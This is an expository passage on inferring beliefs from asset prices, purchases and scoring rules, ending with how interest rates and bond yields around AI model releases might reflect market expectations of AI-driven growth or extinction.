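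For a fall of at least 10 percent within 37 days, the typical range for this investor's probability runs from 1.97 to 4.53 percent. With only the two puts whose strikes are nearest to the 10 percent fall, the typical range is 13.8 percentage points wide. Adding six more nearby puts narrows it to 3.4 points, and adding all the remaining options narrows it only to 2.4. The range is also widest when people most want to know the probability. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, both ends jumped and the range widened.

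These figures assume that the index will not rise to more than five times its expected level. Without some such limit, the lower end of the range drops to zero. The three calls from earlier show why. Suppose the index is at 100 today, there is no interest, and the state prices of 80 and 100 are both 0.3. The remaining 0.4 is split between 110 and one higher level, which the quotes do not determine. Every row below matches all three call prices exactly.

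| Highest level | Its state price | Investor's belief in the highest level | Investor's belief in a fall to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.2 | 28% | 18.8% |
| 210 | 0.02 | 8% | 18.5% |
| 1,110 | 0.002 | 20% | 15.7% |
| 10,110 | 0.0002 | 68% | 6.4% |
| 100,110 | 0.00002 | 95% | 0.9% |

An investor whose wealth had risen a thousandfold would hardly value another dollar. If they still pay even a tiny sum for a dollar in that state, they must think the state very likely, which leaves little probability for a fall. Nobody expects shares to rise a thousandfold in a month, so a limit is reasonable. Zhuang also found that the exact limit hardly matters, since moving it from twice to ten times the expected level typically lowered the bottom of the range by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But the limit is an assumption about investors' beliefs that cannot be inferred from option prices.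 With logarithmic utility this problem does not arise, and the probability investors assign to a fall to 80 is 24 percent in every row.

Other evidence casts doubt on the assumption that a dollar is always worth less to an investor when the index is higher. Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026), in *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, estimated the value of a dollar at each level of the S&P 500, after adjusting for how volatile the market was at the time. Their estimates form a W-shaped curve, most clearly for options with longer to run. A dollar is worth most after a large fall or a large rise, with a smaller hump in the middle. They show that the hump could result from changes in volatility.

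Their estimates predicted the extra return on shares better than existing benchmarks did. However, they had chosen the discount factor so that past option payoffs matched past prices on average. Reading the estimates as beliefs therefore requires assuming that investors' expectations were right on average, which an observer might want to test. For inflation, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) suggests comparing the probabilities implied by options with people's survey answers. The gap measures how much people value money when inflation is high or low, but the information about beliefs comes from the survey.

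### How many securities would be enough

A complete market for 20 yes-or-no questions needs more than a million securities. Pennock and Wellman (2000) argue in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* that people may be able to share their risks with far fewer, using bets that are called off if a condition fails, like Kalshi's contract on Khamenei. If the answer to each question depends only on the answer to the one before, 39 such bets can be enough, one for the first question and two for each of the rest. But this pattern has to hold in traders' risk-neutral probabilities, which reflect both their beliefs and how much a dollar is worth to them in each outcome. A flood and a strike may be unrelated, but a dollar is worth more to someone who suffers both, and that can link the prices of bets on them.

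Learning what traders know can take many more securities. In *Designing Informative Securities*, Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012) describe a market with one security, which pays a dollar if a candidate wins a presidential election. A political analyst knows whether the result of the Iowa caucus, an early vote to choose a party's candidate, will match the result of the election. A caucus-goer knows who will win Iowa. Together they could predict the election with certainty. But if all four combinations of results seemed equally likely beforehand, each of them alone still gives the candidate an even chance and values the security at 50 cents. Its price therefore stays the same whatever they have learned.

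A second security, on the Iowa caucus, solves the problem. When the caucus-goer trades it, the analyst works out from the price change who will win the election, then reveals the answer by trading. The organizer has to offer a security on an event that is of no interest in itself.

Chen and colleagues proved that this can happen on a huge scale. Suppose an organizer wants to learn the probability of one event, E, as accurately as if every trader had revealed their private information, and wants this to work whatever kind of information the traders have. The market then needs at least

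min(number of states in E, number of states outside E) − 1

securities, none of which is a combination of the others. With 1,000 states, of which 500 belong to the event, that is 499. An American presidential election has more than 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of state results. If a candidate wins in about half of them, the minimum runs to hundreds of trillions.

The proof builds a larger version of the Iowa problem. With too few securities, two different mixtures of states inside the event must give every security the same average payoff, as must two mixtures outside it. The proof then constructs two traders, each of whose private information always leaves two possibilities, a mixture inside the event and a mixture outside it. That information doesn't change what either trader would pay for any security, but if they pooled it, they would know whether the event had occurred.

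A market can have the minimum number of securities given by the formula and still not reveal what traders know. Suppose the index can end at 500 levels, each in war or in peace. War then accounts for 500 of the 1,000 states, and a market with 499 different index options reaches the minimum. Its prices could still fail to reveal a trader's knowledge that war was coming, because each option pays the same in war as in peace at any given level. Chen and colleagues also assume that traders care only about their average profit, so their result does not address the problem of separating belief from the value of money.

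The requirement is so large because the market must work for every possible pattern of private information. If the organizer knows what each trader might have learned, and the traders' combined information would identify the state, one security is enough. In the Iowa case, it could pay $1 if the two results match or $10 if they differ, plus $100 if the candidate wins Iowa or $1,000 if the candidate loses there. The four possible totals are $101, $110, $1,001 and $1,010. Once both traders have acted on what they know, the price settles at one of these totals and shows which results to expect. Few people would recognize this security as a bet on an election, and an organizer who did not know what the traders might have learned could not design it.

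## One investor with hidden stakes: when choices identify beliefs

An option's price reflects the beliefs, wealth and risk attitudes of everyone who trades it. An observer who watches one investor doesn't have to separate different people's beliefs, and can also see how that investor's purchases change with prices. In *The identification of beliefs from asset demand*, Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015) showed that these purchases can reveal the investor's beliefs even if the market is incomplete and the observer knows nothing about the investor's tastes or future income. The exceptions include some of the preferences economists assume most often.

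### The investor and the observer

The investor in Kubler and Polemarchakis's model has some money today and divides it between consumption and assets. Next year, one of several states will occur. In state s the investor receives an income eₛ, such as wages that nobody will insure, plus whatever the assets pay. If x₀ is consumption today and xₛ is consumption in state s, the investor chooses the portfolio that maximizes

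u(x₀) + β × (π₁u(x₁) + … + π_S u(x_S)),

where πₛ is the investor's probability for state s, u is utility, and β is the weight the investor gives to next year relative to today. A patient investor has a high β.

The observer sees how much the investor consumes today and which assets they buy, for every combination of prices and starting wealth within some range. The investor's beliefs stay the same throughout. The observer does not know u, β, the investor's probabilities or future income, or even how many states the investor has in mind.

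An investor who has finished trading cannot gain by buying a little more or less of anything. For an asset that costs q and pays rₛ in state s, this means that

q × u′(x₀) = β × (π₁r₁u′(x₁) + … + π_S r_S u′(x_S)).

The left side is the value of the consumption the investor gives up today to buy one more unit, and the right side is the expected value of what that unit will pay.

The observer can use this equation to work out the investor's utility before knowing anything about their beliefs. Suppose prices and wealth change so that the investor consumes twice as much today but chooses the same portfolio. The right side has not changed, so q × u′(x₀) must be the same as before. If the price has doubled, marginal utility must have halved, as it does with logarithmic utility. By repeating this comparison, the observer can trace u′ over the observed range of consumption. Kubler and Polemarchakis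 assume that u is *analytic*, so its shape over any small range determines its shape everywhere else.

### What purchases of a single bond can reveal

Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility and a β of 1 will earn either 1 or 3 next year and thinks the two equally likely. The only asset is a bond that pays 1 in both states. This market is incomplete, because no portfolio pays more in one state than in the other. When the investor consumes 1 today, the price at which they want to hold exactly y bonds is

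q = 0.5/(1 + y) + 0.5/(3 + y).

The table compares this investor with two others who feel certain about their income. A negative number of bonds is a debt.

| Bonds held | Price if income is 1 or 3, equally likely | Price if income is certainly 1.5 | Price if income is certainly 1.286 and β is 0.857 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 5.238 | 1.667 | 2.222 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
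| 2 | 0.267 | 0.286 | 0.261 |

All three investors would hold no bonds at a price of 0.667, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell them apart. Seeing the choice at a second price rules out the investor in the third column, and seeing it at a third price rules out the less patient investor in the last column.

Borrowing separates them most clearly. Someone who may earn only 1 and owes 0.9 could be left with 0.1 to live on, so they will borrow that much only if lenders pay a high price for the debt. As the debt approaches 1, the price they require rises without limit, which shows that 1 is the lowest income they consider possible. The speed of the rise shows how likely they think that income is. At a debt of 0.9, the price multiplied by the remaining 0.1 is 0.52, and this product approaches the true probability of 0.5 as the debt approaches 1.

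Kubler and Polemarchakis's theorem says when this kind of reasoning works. For each state, write the investor's utility as a function of the portfolio,

fₛ(y) = u(eₛ + what portfolio y pays in state s).

Suppose u is analytic and none of its derivatives is zero. Then purchases identify the investor's beliefs exactly when these functions and the constant function are *linearly independent* for every possible list of different states. This means that a weighted sum of these functions stays constant as the portfolio changes only if all the weights are zero.

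To see why the condition is necessary, suppose f₁ exceeds f₂ by 5 for every portfolio. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from state 2 to state 1 then raises the investor's expected utility by 0.5 for every portfolio. The investor has no reason to buy anything different, so the observer cannot detect the change in belief. The condition is also sufficient, because the observer can differentiate the investor's equation repeatedly to get new equations, and if the functions are independent, only one set of probabilities solves them all.

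Unlike Ross's recovery theorem, the theorem does not require a complete market, but it requires an enormous amount of accurate data about one person. The prices that the first and last investors in the table would pay for two bonds differ by only about 2 percent, and real people are seldom that consistent. Kubler and Polemarchakis also extend the argument to a group's total purchases. For this, the observer must be able to see how the total changes with each member's wealth, and each member's purchases of one asset must respond to wealth differently enough from their purchases of another.

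No amount of data can reveal the probability the investor assigns to a state in which no asset pays. The investor's equation multiplies each state's probability by the asset's payment there, so that state drops out. If the investor comes to think it more likely, the other probabilities shrink in proportion, which has the same effect as a lower β. A perfectly patient investor, with a β of 1, who thinks such a state 5 percent likely makes the same purchases as one who thinks it impossible and has a β of 0.95.

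### Investors whose beliefs stay hidden

Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility can buy only one risky asset and will have no other income next year. If the asset pays ten times as much in some state, each unit brings ten times as much money there, but each extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to the investor. These effects cancel, so at every price the investor spends the fraction β/(1 + β) of their wealth on the asset (half if β is 1), whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about its payoff.

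A safe bond solves the problem. Suppose the bond pays no interest and a stock costing 1 pays either 2 or 0.5. A logarithmic investor who gives the good outcome a probability of π puts a fraction 3π − 1 of their savings into the stock, which is 50 percent if π is 0.5 and 80 percent if π is 0.6. A second risky asset may not help. If both risky assets pay twice as much in one state as in another, the investor's purchases reveal only the total probability of the two states.

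Quadratic utility also hides beliefs, because an investor who has it cares only about the average and variance of their consumption. A gamble that wins or loses $1 with equal chances has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and so does one that loses $2 a fifth of the time and wins 50 cents otherwise. The investor would therefore make the same purchases whether or not they feared a rare large loss.

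The most troublesome case is *constant absolute risk aversion*, under which people feel the same way about a gamble however rich they are. If utility is −e⁻ˣ, marginal utility in state s is e to the power of minus income, multiplied by a term that depends only on the portfolio. Each probability then enters the investor's equation only through the product

πₛ × e^(−eₛ).

The observer can learn this product but cannot separate the belief from the income.

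For example, suppose an investor thinks a boom and a slump are equally likely and expects to earn ln 2 (about 0.69) more in the boom, or about $6,900 if one unit is $10,000. The product for the boom is then half the product for the slump. A second investor thinks the slump has a probability of 2/3 and expects the same income in both states, about $2,900 above the first investor's slump income. In each state, the two investors have the same product, so they buy the same assets at every price, even though the first is insuring against a pay cut and the second is pessimistic about the economy. Even with a complete set of Arrow securities, an observer would need to see their incomes to tell them apart.

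Hidden income doesn't cause this problem for utility functions like the logarithm, under which extra money becomes extremely valuable as consumption approaches zero. But an observer would have to see choices over a wide range of wealth to know which kind of utility function an investor has, because the curves look much alike over a narrow range.

All this assumes that the investor maximizes expected utility. Polemarchakis and Selden, in *Incomplete Markets and the Observability of Risk Preference Properties*, had already shown that purchases in an incomplete market can almost never confirm that assumption. Even an observer who knows the probabilities and every asset's payments cannot tell whether the investor maximizes expected utility, dislikes risk or always prefers more money to less. The investor chooses only among the payoffs that portfolios can produce, so people with very different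 preferences over other payoffs may choose the same portfolios. This does not contradict Kubler and Polemarchakis, who take expected utility as given and then recover the beliefs.

### Paying for an honest probability

An experimenter who cannot observe someone at hundreds of prices can simply ask for a probability and pay for accuracy. A scoring rule sets the payment according to the reported probability, q, and whether the event happens. The rule is *proper* if a risk-neutral person earns the most on average by reporting their true probability, p. The popular quadratic rule pays

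1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens, and 1 − q² if it does not.

Someone who thinks rain is 60 percent likely expects to earn 76 cents by reporting 60 percent, 75 cents by reporting 50 percent and 72 cents by reporting 80 percent.

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, describe how to construct every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event. Each rule comes from a curve g that bends upward. If a person believes the event has probability p but reports q, their expected payoff is the height at p of the line tangent to g at q. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at q, so the person does best by reporting p.

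People who dislike risk shade their reports toward 50 percent, where the quadratic rule pays 75 cents whatever happens. Smaller payments eventually remove this distortion, although Armantier and Treich show that for some people a modest cut makes it worse. No reduction in the payment removes the effect of an outside stake. For any proper rule, a person who maximizes expected utility reports

reported odds = true odds × (marginal utility if the event happens / marginal utility if it does not).

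The farmer with cut hay in the field thinks rain is 60 percent likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose the farmer has logarithmic utility and will have $10,000 if it rains and $20,000 if it stays dry. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to the farmer if it rains, so under a scoring rule that pays at most a dollar, the farmer reports odds of about 3 to 1, or 75 percent. An umbrella seller with the same belief, who will have $20,000 if it rains and $10,000 if it stays dry, reports odds of 0.75 to 1, or 43 percent. Both reports are risk-neutral probabilities, so a scoring rule, like a market price, doesn't separate beliefs from stakes.

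People can also give themselves a stake by betting. Suppose the farmer can bet on rain at odds that return k dollars of profit for each dollar risked. Raising the report also moves money into the rainy state, and near a report of q it gains 1 − q there for every q it loses in the dry state. A risk-averse person will use whichever method is cheaper until the two cost the same, which happens when (1 − q)/q = k, or

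q = 1/(1 + k).

The report is 50 percent if the bet doubles the farmer's money (k = 1) and 25 percent if it quadruples the money (k = 3). Armantier and Treich prove that a person's belief has no effect on the report as long as they bet some but not all of what they can. The formula also gives the price of a security that pays a dollar if it rains, so the experimenter learns only a price that was already public.

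### When the experimenter cannot see the stake

A report of 75 percent could come from the farmer, from someone with no stake who thinks rain 75 percent likely, or from an umbrella seller who thinks it 86 percent likely. Karni and Safra (1995), in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*, proved a general result of this kind. As Armantier and Treich summarize it, an experimenter who cannot observe a person's stakes cannot elicit unbiased beliefs from the rates at which that person trades small amounts of money between states. This remains true even if the experimenter knows the person's utility function and can run several experiments.

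Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler drew attention to the problem in 1988, in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. The simplest remedy is to ask only people who have no stake in the event. If a stake is unavoidable, an experimenter who knows the person's wealth and utility can reverse the distortion. In the farmer's case, that means halving the 3 to 1 odds to 1.5 to 1.

*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) proposes two kinds of procedure for people whose wealth the experimenter cannot see. One relies on utility having an upper and a lower limit. Utility then levels off for very large gains and losses, so a person's other wealth hardly affects their choice between gambles with such outcomes. Few experimenters could afford to offer these gambles.

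The other kind infers the hidden wealth from the person's choices before asking about beliefs. Suppose an experimenter knows that the farmer has logarithmic utility and gives the farmer $10,000 whatever the weather. The farmer then has $20,000 if it rains and $30,000 if it stays dry, so the reported odds of rain fall to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. Someone with no stake who believed 75 percent would still report 75 percent. This gets around the impossibility result because the gift is large enough to change how much a dollar matters to the farmer. It would fail if the farmer had constant absolute risk aversion, because the gift would not change the report.

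A harder problem arises if a person's utility depends on the state as well as on their wealth. People may enjoy the same money more when they are healthy, or need it more when they are ill. Suppose Clara thinks she has one chance in three of falling ill, and every sum of money gives her twice as much utility if she does. Dan thinks he has an even chance of falling ill, and money gives him the same utility either way. Clara's probability times utility is 2/3 × 1 if she stays well and 1/3 × 2 if she falls ill, so she weighs the states equally, as Dan does. If they have the same wealth and otherwise the same tastes, they will make the same choice between any two bets, of any size.

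Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage all tacitly assumed that utility does not depend on the state. Their axioms do not imply this, so the probabilities they derive from choices may not be the person's beliefs. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, set out a version of Savage's theory without the assumption, in which more than one set of probabilities fits the same preferences. Savage's promise to replace both eggs removes the stake in breakfast, but it would not remove a difference like Clara's. Kubler and Polemarchakis's theorem also assumes that utility does not depend on the state. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, describes an experiment that could recover beliefs without that assumption.

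### Dice, stakes and side bets in Ouagadougou

Armantier and Treich tested the effects of stakes and betting in Burkina Faso in June 2009. They recruited 301 current and former university students and asked each to judge the likelihood of 30 events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice. The dice fixed each event's probability, between 3 and 90 percent, so Armantier and Treich could compare each report with the right answer. The students chose from a table of 149 pairs of payments instead of stating a probability. The payments followed a quadratic scoring rule with a maximum of 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9.

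Each student took part in one of seven versions. In two of them, the student received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. In two others, the student could bet up to 2,000 francs on the event, and a winning bet paid back two or four times the amount. The remaining three were a control, a version with payments ten times as large, and a version in which students received a flat fee and only imagined the larger payments.

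The table gives typical reports, taken from the curves Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers about the simplest events. The last column shows the probability at which the typical report was correct.

| Version | Report for a 15% event | Report for an 80% event | Correct at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 74% | 48% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 25% | 69% | 43% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | 26% | 64% | 39% |
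| Bet that doubles the money | 30% | 69% | 49% |
| Bet that quadruples the money | 27% | 64% | 40% |
| Ten times the payment | 40% | 61% | 50% |
| Imaginary payment | 18% | 78% | 50% |

The bonuses lowered reports for likely events, as the theory predicts. A student who expected to win the bonus could report a lower probability and so collect more from the scoring rule if they didn't win it. But the effect was smaller than predicted. The theory predicted that reports would be too low for every event with a probability above 25 percent under the small bonus, and for all events under the large one. In both versions, students reported too high a probability for unlikely events.

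Side bets had a similar effect. The students bet heavily on likely events and lowered their reports, using the scoring rule to insure the bet. In theory, they should have reported 50 or 25 percent for a wide range of events, but they did not go that far.

Larger payments made the reports much worse, because they gave students more reason to avoid risk. The imaginary payments produced the least biased reports but also the most careless ones. Students in that version put neighboring events in the wrong order 1.7 times on average in the simplest set of ten, compared with 1.1 times in the control. Researchers who pay for beliefs to get careful answers may therefore introduce bias.

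Part of the distortion may have come from difficulty calculating the probabilities. Reports were less accurate when students had to work out the chance that the sum of the two dice would fall in some range, even though the true probabilities were the same as in the simplest set. Someone who maximized expected utility and could do the arithmetic would have given the same answers in both sets.

### Two games with different results

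Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, looked for hedging in a more typical economics experiment and found none. Sixty students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played a game in pairs. The first player could take a safe 10 points or cooperate, which earned them 14 points if the second player also cooperated and 7 if not. Each student chose for both roles and guessed how many of the nine others in their session had chosen to cooperate as second player. They could earn up to 15 points for the guess, under a quadratic scoring rule.

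Half of the students received money for both the game and the guess. They could hedge by cooperating and then guessing low, so that the guess would earn more if the others turned out to be selfish. The rest received money for only one of the two, at twice the exchange rate, and the computer picked which one at random. They had no reason to hedge, because they would never receive both payments. If students were hedging, those in the first group should have cooperated more often as first players or made lower guesses when they did. But 16 of 30 cooperated in the first group and 17 of 30 in the second, and their average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18.

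Blanco and colleagues also tried a version that looked like an investment decision. They told 38 students that each of nine imaginary stocks had a 51 percent chance of doing well. The students could invest in one, and then guessed how many of the nine would do well. The best guess was five, but someone who invested could reduce their risk at almost no cost by guessing four. Only 2 of the 25 investors did so, while 4 guessed six, which made no sense as a hedge.

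The conclusion changed when the researchers added a simpler game. In *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010), two players in Copenhagen each chose A or B and won a prize if their choices matched. Each could also win an equal prize by correctly guessing the other's choice. A player who chose A and guessed B was certain to win exactly one prize, while a player who chose and guessed A would win two or none. For a moderately risk-averse player (one whose utility equals the square root of money), the safe combination is better unless the player is more than 71 percent sure of the other's choice.

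Here many players did hedge, and a sizable share stated a belief that contradicted their own choice. Others explained in a questionnaire how to hedge, but wrote that they expected their partner to do it and chose their best reply to that. Paying players for their guesses therefore changed how people played the game, including some who did not hedge.

The games differ in how much a false guess could reduce a player's risk. In the coordination game, it removed all the risk. In the London game, a cooperator could lose 7 points if the other player was selfish. Lowering the guess from six to five gained only one point if three of the others cooperated, and lost one if eight did. The chance to hedge was also harder to notice there. In Ouagadougou, by contrast, the bonus could be twice the largest payment for the report, and each student faced the same choice for 30 events.

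The London experiment was also too small to rule out moderate hedging. Guesses varied so much that the average among cooperators could have differed between the two groups by about one person in nine, or 11 percentage points, without Blanco and colleagues reliably detecting it. By comparison, the bonuses in Ouagadougou lowered reports for an 80 percent event by only 5 to 10 points.

Random payment is a good but imperfect remedy in the laboratory. Some players in Copenhagen still chose one letter and guessed the other when they knew they would receive only one payment. A few explained that this gave them a known 50 percent chance of winning, which they preferred to a chance they could not judge. Outside the laboratory, an experimenter can't use random payment to remove a person's stake in a mortgage or job. Armantier and Treich conclude that scoring rules may fail to recover beliefs in the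 field, where stakes are often large and hidden.

### Questions that change the choice

Random payment also doesn't ensure honest choices when people are asked about a choice of their own. Suppose a student takes a multiple-choice test and then reports the probability that their answer is right. They think A is the most likely answer, with a 40 percent chance, and they know that D is wrong. If they choose A and report honestly, a quadratic rule with a maximum of a dollar pays 76 cents on average. If they choose D and report zero, it pays a dollar for certain. When the student is equally likely to be paid for the test or for the report, choosing D earns more on average if a right answer pays less than 60 cents.

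Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, ask which questions a researcher can pay people to answer without giving them a reason to change their choice. To keep attitudes to risk out of the problem, they assume this payment is a chance of winning a fixed prize.

For the student, they recommend a version of a method by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The student reports a probability r that their answer is right, and a computer draws a number z between 0 and 1. If z is no higher than r, the student wins the prize if their answer is right. If z is higher, the student wins it with probability z. A student who thinks their answer has a probability q of being right does best to report q, because they then always get the higher of the two chances, q and z. Their overall probability of winning is (1 + q²)/2, which is 58 percent for answer A and 50 percent for answer D, so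 the student has no reason to choose D.

Pęski and Stewart prove that a suitable payment always exists if the question is *aligned* with the original task. A question is aligned if it asks for the average payoff the person expects from their choice, or for that payoff plus an amount that doesn't depend on the choice. It stays aligned if the researcher rescales it. For example, the researcher can always ask how much the person expects to lose by not knowing the best choice. In many tasks, however, they can't ask how likely the choice is to be the best one, because this probability doesn't reflect how much a mistake would reduce the payoff.

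Researchers can't pay students for accurate answers to some natural questions about a test without giving them a reason to change their test answers. Suppose a test asks the same question four times, with the same four options, and the researcher asks how likely the student is to get at least one answer right. An unsure student can answer A, B, C and D in turn and truthfully report 100 percent, even though giving their best answer all four times would be the better way to score points. The researcher can instead ask how many answers the student expects to get right, since giving their best answer each time then helps the student on both the test and the prediction.

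## Human extinction and bond yields: a state in which no security pays

A researcher can pay someone for an accurate probability only if both are alive when the outcome is known. Suppose a company sells a security that pays $100 if humanity dies out before 2050. Nobody could collect the money, so the security is worth nothing to a buyer whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 90 percent. The state price of extinction is zero, because money has no value when nobody is left to spend it.

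The opposite security, which pays $100 if humanity survives until 2050, is an ordinary bond. Every bond, share and savings account pays only if somebody is there to receive the money, so people who fear extinction should value all of them less. But impatient people also value them less. Kubler and Polemarchakis showed that a higher chance of a state in which no asset pays has the same effect on an investor's purchases as a lower weight on the future. Economists have tried to separate the two explanations by asking whether interest rates are higher than ordinary impatience would explain, and by watching how rates move after news about AI.

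### Extinction risk, growth and the interest rate

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using interest rates to forecast advanced AI. They consider two scenarios, one in which AI raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year and one in which it kills everyone. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon. The same is true if they expect to be far richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later than it does now. In both cases borrowers must offer a higher return to attract savings, so the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) should rise.

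For small percentages, the standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + extinction risk + risk aversion × growth.

Extinction risk is the probability per year that humanity goes extinct. Risk aversion measures how quickly marginal utility falls as people get richer, and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If there is a 2 percent chance that nobody will be alive next year to receive a bond's payment, the bond must pay about 2 percent more for a saver to buy it. If the saver is certain to survive but will be 2 percent richer, logarithmic utility makes each dollar worth about 2 percent less to them, so the bond must again pay about 2 percent more.

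The table assumes that impatience adds 1 percent.

| Extinction risk per year | Growth per year | Interest rate if risk aversion is 1 | Interest rate if risk aversion is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

If risk aversion is 1, an interest rate of 3 percent could mean that people expect steady growth and no danger, or no growth and a 2 percent chance of extinction every year. If risk aversion is 2, the rates differ, but an observer would still need to know how much growth people expect to infer anything about extinction.

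This ambiguity matters less to someone who only wants to know whether markets expect AI to change the world at all. By the same formula, growth of 30 percent would raise the interest rate to 31 percent, far above anything in the data. In their original essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would. Rates were still lower than Silicon Valley's hopes for growth would imply when Halperin discussed the question in March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

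The evidence for the growth part of the formula is reasonable but noisy. Using data from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues compared changes in real interest rates with changes in professional forecasts of growth over ten years. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

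Nobody has comparable data on extinction, so the evidence comes from individuals. In Malawi, people began to save more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how much a shared danger would move interest rates.

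Growth can also fail to raise interest rates. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may remain as useful as before, however rich they become. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

Uncertainty can also cancel the effect of growth on interest rates. Suppose people with logarithmic utility think that AI will either double their consumption or cut it by a third, with equal chances. On average, they expect to consume a third more. But a dollar will be worth half as much to them as it is now if consumption doubles, and one and a half times as much if it falls, so on average it will be worth the same as now. The interest rate is therefore the same as if they expected no growth. Wachter and Wachter found a similar effect in 2026, when they used spending on AI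 to estimate how much growth investors expect. They estimated about 7 percent a year, but with growth so uncertain that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, such as the age of the population. Changes in rates over a few weeks around AI news are easier to interpret, because people's patience is unlikely to change in that time. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026) studies US government bonds around the release of major AI models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

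A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the government repays it, so yields fall when bond prices rise. Yields fell around impressive AI releases, although the formula suggests they should have risen if investors expected better AI to bring rapid growth or extinction. For bonds of some maturities, the average fall was more than ten basis points, or 0.1 percentage points. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks afterward.

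Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce such a fall. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years and repeated this 5,000 times. In another, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days.

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast events without betting money. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier in the weeks around 17 releases, which they counted as signs of faster progress than expected. The date moved later around 13 releases.

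The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the observed one, adjusted for the number of bonds tested. The windows extend 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
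| Faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is strongest for the shorter window and for releases that suggested faster progress. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved up by more. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, was 0.50 for ordinary ten-year bonds. In the longer window it was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

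A few unusual weeks could have produced the pattern. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after leaving out any single date, but the result for faster releases was no longer significant when they left out certain pairs or trios of dates. The first test also assumes that companies don't time their releases around other events that move bond prices. The result for faster releases still held at long maturities when the researchers drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and similar events.

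The choice of models may matter more. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases, including 23 of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the typical closed release and rose by about ten around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. The two kinds use similar technology, so it is hard to see why news about one should make extinction seem more likely and news about the other less likely. Investors may instead care about who will profit from AI.

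### What a ratio of two prices can rule out

If the falls in yields reflect beliefs about AI, investors may have come to think extinction or extreme abundance less likely. If everyone has all they could want, an extra dollar is as useless as it is after extinction. The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) called these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and noted that they have the same effect on prices.

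In both outcomes the stochastic discount factor, the weight that turns a future payoff into a price today, is zero. The usual theory rules this out because it would create an arbitrage opportunity, but Andrews and Farboodi allow it because no one would want even a free claim on money after extinction.

They then compare two government bonds that mature on the same day. One pays a fixed number of dollars, and the other's payment rises with inflation. Suppose investors who were certain that money would still have value in ten years would pay 60 cents for the ordinary bond and 80 cents for the inflation-protected one. If they put the chance of this at 90 percent, they would pay 54 and 72 cents. At 45 percent, they would pay 27 and 36 cents. The ordinary bond costs three quarters as much as the protected one in every case.

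The ratio of ordinary to inflation-protected bond prices therefore depends only on what investors expect if money keeps its value, much as the price of Kalshi's contract on Khamenei depended only on what traders expected if he did not die in office. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio rose around AI releases for bonds of about nine years or longer. A change in the probability of doom or bliss could not have raised it alone, so investors must have changed their expectations for the case in which money keeps its value. They may have expected less inflation. The probability of extinction may also have changed, but an observer could not detect that from the ratio.

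### How large a change in belief?

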